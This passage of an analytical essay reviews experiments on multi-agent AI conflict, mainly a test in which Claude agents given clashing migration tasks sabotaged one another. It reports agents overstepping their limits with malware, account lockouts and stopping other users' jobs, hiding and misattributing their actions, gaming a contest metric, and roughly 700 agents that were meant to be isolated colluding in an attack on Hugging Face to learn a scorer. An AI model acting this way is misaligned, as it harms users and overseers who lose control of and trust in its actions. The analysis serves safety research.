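Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Fierce competition between sellers of the same good should also lead to matching prices, but close to cost. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far above 10 the matched prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report. Huang and colleagues tracked prices in a similar game, where three sellers with a cost of 10 could send each other messages for ten rounds. Prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in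 none of five when the sellers were advised to think long-term, and in three of five when they were also given a patient, reward-seeking personality. These results suggest that such agents can collude but often don't.

Collusion is the opposite failure to destructive rivalry. The agents sharing a queue flooded it, though all of them would have been better off if each had held back. The sellers avoided undercutting each other, and their customers paid higher prices as a result. Undercutting hurts rival sellers just as flooding a queue hurts its other users, but the public wants sellers to undercut each other.

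A remedy for one failure can therefore cause the other. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents agree on fair use of a queue, but a private channel helped the sellers fix prices. Communication also does not guarantee cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lost reward. The sellers probably did better partly because a public price board exposes anyone who undercuts the agreed price, whereas an agent in a crowded queue may not know who is flooding it.

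### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents may also share resources on behalf of different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, including a clinic's calendar, group food orders and a queue for merging software changes.

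In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible total when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. A coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% with messages, 2% without messages and 32% for a coordinator.

Much of this loss came from inaction. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, possibly because stopping a minor job freed money for an important one, though the user who lost the job might still object. The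 interference was mild compared with Anthropic's code-migration test, in which Claude agents sabotaged one another over a shared codebase.

The comparison doesn't isolate competition, because the coordinator could also see every user's request. Missing information clearly mattered in the group orders and bookings, where one user had a special request. Another agent placed the order and usually received this request as a message, but the message reached its working context before checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

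Better instructions helped in the clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of patients, and for 95.3% when told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. A coordinator without those instructions succeeded for 84.3%. The comparison would be fairer if the coordinator had received them too.

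## Claude agents that sabotaged one another over a shared codebase

In Anthropic's code-migration test, three copies of the same Claude model had conflicting instructions, so only one could do what it was told. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all three worked on a fourth, which held an application's Python backend (the part that runs on a server). Anthropic told one agent to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and told none of them about the others.

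Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model. The agents had root access to the shared machine, so any of them could shut the others out.

To see how the trouble could start, suppose the Rust agent installs its version of the backend and checks that it works. Ten minutes later, the Go agent finds a backend that isn't in Go and replaces it. When the Rust agent looks again, its work is gone, and it can't yet tell whether the cause is another agent with a different assignment, a faulty script or a saboteur.

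With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. The sabotage gave them real evidence of hostility, so a belief that was false at the start of a run soon became true.

The attacks grew more aggressive and eventually included self-replicating malware. Agents disabled one another's accounts and repeatedly shut down rival programs. They also hid what they were doing. One Opus 4.8 agent disguised a hostile program as routine system monitoring, and an Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass its Rust backend off as the TypeScript one. Some agents made their malicious code look like another agent's work, which could turn their rivals against each other.

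### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes:

- Force: one agent ended the conflict by cutting off the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up and refused to take part.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way.
- No settlement: the conflict was still unresolved at the end of the run.

About 118 of 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

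In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions and that nobody had set out to harm them. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. The Opus 4.8 agent with the disguised program wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

Anthropic's truce figure describes only how runs ended. It includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first won by force and later gave the others their access back. An agent that has just shown it can lock the others out may get better terms. It would be useful to know how often the agent that struck first ended up with its own language installed.

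The settlement times also need careful interpretation, because a quick settlement can be a bad one. An agent that locks out both rivals in the first ten minutes settles the conflict faster than three agents that spend an hour negotiating.

### The agents' own tournament

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language and agreed that the winner would keep the codebase.

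In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent suggested that the agents agree on an objective criterion they could all check. In its private reasoning, it noted that Rust would probably win and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", or choosing the measure that suited it best. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase without further trouble.

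The choice of measure can decide such a contest before it starts. In this invented example, each language has one measure on which it wins:

| | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered per second | 50,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Seconds to build the program | 90 | 5 | 20 |
| Developers on the team who know the language | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The contest could be unfair even if every figure in the table was accurate. Speed is a sensible goal for a backend, and the Rust agent's proposal did stop the fighting. But the agent's worry was about how its choice would look to the others. It would be fairer to ask the program's owners what they needed, or at least to let each agent name one measure before anyone ran a test.

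*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) makes the related complaint that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users' requests were dropped in a deal between the agents. Some requests had to fail, since the instructions were incompatible. The stronger objection is that the agents had no authority to give up their users' requests, and a person in charge of the project could have picked a language in a minute. A truce that ends with a request for human help is therefore better than one settled by a tournament, although Anthropic counts both as truces in its figures.

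The losers' behaviour is also a clue to what the agents were pursuing. Suppose an agent cares only about getting its own language installed, and has a 5% chance of succeeding if it fights on and a 20% chance if it enters a tournament. It should enter the tournament, but if it loses, it should go back to fighting, because a 5% chance is better than none. The Go and TypeScript agents kept to the agreement after losing. Unless they expected a new attack to fail completely, something else probably restrained them, such as a tendency to keep promises or a judgement that the fight was doing too much damage.

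### Why did the agents attack?

Contradictory instructions made conflict likely, but they can't explain why the Opus 4.6 agents reached far fewer truces than the Mythos 5 agents, which had the same instructions.

Another Anthropic test comes closest to a comparison without contradictory instructions. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase, and their work often clashed. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged very few. Anthropic describes the rest as conflicting and abandoned, and doesn't mention sabotage. This suggests that having a common goal matters, but the game builders also knew about one another and had a discussion forum, which could also explain the lack of reported sabotage.

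Alternatively, the agents may have taken their instructions too literally. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy new shoes, which implies unstated limits on size and price. Likewise, someone who asks for a backend in Rust presumably doesn't want the agent to attack a colleague's account to get it.

In their reasoning, the agents didn't always overlook the unstated limits. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off its rivals and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed the harm against an endless conflict that would leave the live system unusable. It was considering whether to override the limits partly to keep the system usable, which the system's owners might also want.

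Claude models can also go too far in pursuing a task when they have no rival. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In some cases, the model's internal activations indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. These findings come from other tests, so they don't show what the agents in the migration runs were aware of, but they make it less likely that conflict between agents is the only cause of the behaviour.

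The agents' false belief about their rivals may also have contributed to the sabotage. In the runs that ended well, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and then stopped escalating, as one would expect if the false belief had been driving the attacks. But a model that is more willing to stop may also be more willing to look for an innocent explanation, in which case the new belief wouldn't be what made it stop.

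Some agents also attacked, or planned to, when they understood the situation fairly well. The Mythos Preview agent recognised that its rivals might be colleagues. The Opus 4.6 agent that planned to disguise its backend knew that a rival was trying to keep a TypeScript version running, which should have suggested that the rival had a different assignment.

Claude models don't seem to be suspicious in general. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The Sonnet models were too slow to discount the lying scout, even though they were quick to suspect hostility in the migration test. Having their work undone may trigger the suspicion.

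The last explanation is that the models learned an unsuitable goal in training. Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents overeager, so that small mistakes lead to surprising conflicts. This could happen, for example, if a model trains mostly on tasks that it carries out alone. The obstacles in such tasks are likely to be crashed programs or bad settings, and removing them is right. The goals "finish the user's task" and "remove whatever stops the task from finishing" would then lead to the same actions until the obstacle was somebody else's agent. The Claude agents would in that case be like the runner in the barrel race, which learned to shove orange barrels aside before it encountered another runner who was orange.

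There is some evidence that training can make Claude models hostile to other agents. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting adversarial agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. But Opus 4.8 agents still sabotaged one another in the migration test, so this training can't be the whole explanation there.

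### Tests that could separate the causes

Anthropic tested different models in the same situation. The results can show that models differ in how they end a conflict, but they can't identify what started the attacks, because all the models attacked and all the agents had contradictory instructions, root access and no warning about the others. Changing one of these conditions at a time would help identify the cause.

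| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible instructions | Give all three agents the same target language, still without mentioning the others | The agents stop sabotaging one another |
| Literal pursuit of the task | Add that keeping the shared system safe matters more than finishing the migration | The agents hold back even while they suspect one another |
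| Mistaken belief | Tell each agent at the start about the other two and their instructions | The agents negotiate or ask for help from the beginning |
| A goal learned in training | Test versions of one model from before and after it trained on long solo tasks | Later versions attack more often when they have an equally good chance to |

More than one of these changes might reduce the sabotage, because the causes can interact. An agent's false belief about a rival may do much more harm if the agent cares only about its own task than if it also cares about other people's work.

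Researchers could also run a check like the one for the barrel race, adding an agent that works on an unrelated program on the same machine and never touches the backend. If the Rust agent attacked this bystander too, "remove obstacles" would be too narrow a description of its goal.

Even a clear result in the last row of the table wouldn't prove goal misgeneralisation, because Anthropic's training might have rewarded agents for finishing tasks regardless of the damage. The training records could help show whether it did, particularly any episodes in which an agent could have finished sooner by damaging something that belonged to someone else.

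For now, the sabotage is best described as instrumental harm, because harming a rival could help each agent carry out its assigned task. The task took the place of a reward, as the agents received none during the runs and their weights didn't change. They also stayed highly competent throughout, so this wasn't an ordinary capability failure.

### Does cooperation improve with capability?

Anthropic suspects that, to settle a conflict by themselves, agents have to consider what other agents want and how those agents will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It suspects they also need the judgement to stop and defer to a person when a situation is ambiguous. Deferring is in tension with the independence that makes agents useful, because users want them to get past most obstacles without asking.

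Anthropic describes cooperative behaviour as orthogonal to other capabilities, meaning that a model can become more capable without becoming more cooperative. It adds that a more capable model may resort to force sooner. Its main evidence is that Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

The outcomes don't fit this neatly. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its most capable model yet when it was new, did best. The results could equally mean that cooperation improves with capability, but unevenly. It is hard to tell from a handful of models from one company, because newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their abilities.

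Sonnet 5 is better evidence for Anthropic's view. It reached truces more often than Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. It also did best in the game-building test, where it was the only model whose agents worked on one another's files and still merged a large share of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents also merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. That avoids conflict without requiring much cooperation, and it wouldn't have been possible in the migration test, where every agent needed to replace the same backend. However, Sonnet 5 was the newest model in the game-building test, so a change in training could explain its success.

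Tests of single agents don't seem to predict the outcomes well either. Mythos 5 scores slightly below Mythos Preview on broad measures of safe behaviour in Anthropic's system card, yet Mythos 5 agents reached more truces. This supports Anthropic's claim that agents that behave well individually won't necessarily behave well in a group.

So the evidence supports a weaker claim than orthogonality, namely that greater capability doesn't prevent agents from attacking first, even if the most capable ones usually make peace afterwards. The initial attack may matter more to someone running a live system than whether the agents later make peace.

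### Was the conflict built in?

Several critics think the result was predictable. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, says conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the researchers gave the agents both contradictory tasks and root access. It argues that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, and treats the experiment as a stress test.

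The results are a weak basis for a forecast because all 120 runs repeat a single situation, and a small change to it might produce a very different figure. The number of runs is large enough that chance is not a major concern. If Mythos 5 agents really made peace only 90% of the time, the probability of seeing 118 or more truces would be about 1 in 3,000. The 98% truce rate also doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use will meet a rival. Anthropic says that behaviour it observed in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details. It tested only Claude models and published the results in a blog post, without a formal paper or code.

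The objection is weaker against the findings about how the agents behaved. The instructions guaranteed that the agents would disagree about the language, but didn't require any agent to write malware, disguise it or blame it on another agent. An agent could also have asked for a human as soon as its work disappeared. The differences between models are informative too, since the same built-in conflict led to truces with some models and lockouts with others.

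The experiment had no human comparison. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, also quoted by TechRadar, says that a human developer would send a message and sort the matter out over a few days. That is probably true in an ordinary office, where developers know who their colleagues are and can contact them. The agents had neither advantage at the start. A follow-up experiment could give three programmers the same instructions and powers without introducing them to one another, or give the agents a chat channel from the beginning.

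The agents may also have recognised that the conflict was artificial. According to its system card, Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test, so some of its agents may have made peace because they thought someone was watching. When Anthropic tried to reduce this awareness in other tests, the model's behaviour didn't change dramatically, which is reassuring. Doing the same in the migration runs would show whether the 98% figure still holds when the agents are less aware of being tested.

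Critics and defenders of the experiment can agree on giving agents fewer powers as a precaution. An agent that can't disable another agent's account can't win by locking it out, whatever it believes about its rival. This wouldn't settle which language to use, but a coordinator with real authority could choose one before work began.

### Harm through cooperation

In July 2026, agents caused serious harm by working together when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal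 the answers. What one agent learned about the scorer could help the rest, so they had a reason to cooperate that the three agents with incompatible migrations lacked. Anderson discusses both cases and sees a difficult balance, because agents that readily adopt a group's goals may be easier to draw into an attack like this one, while agents that hold firmly to their own tasks may be more likely to fight over a codebase.
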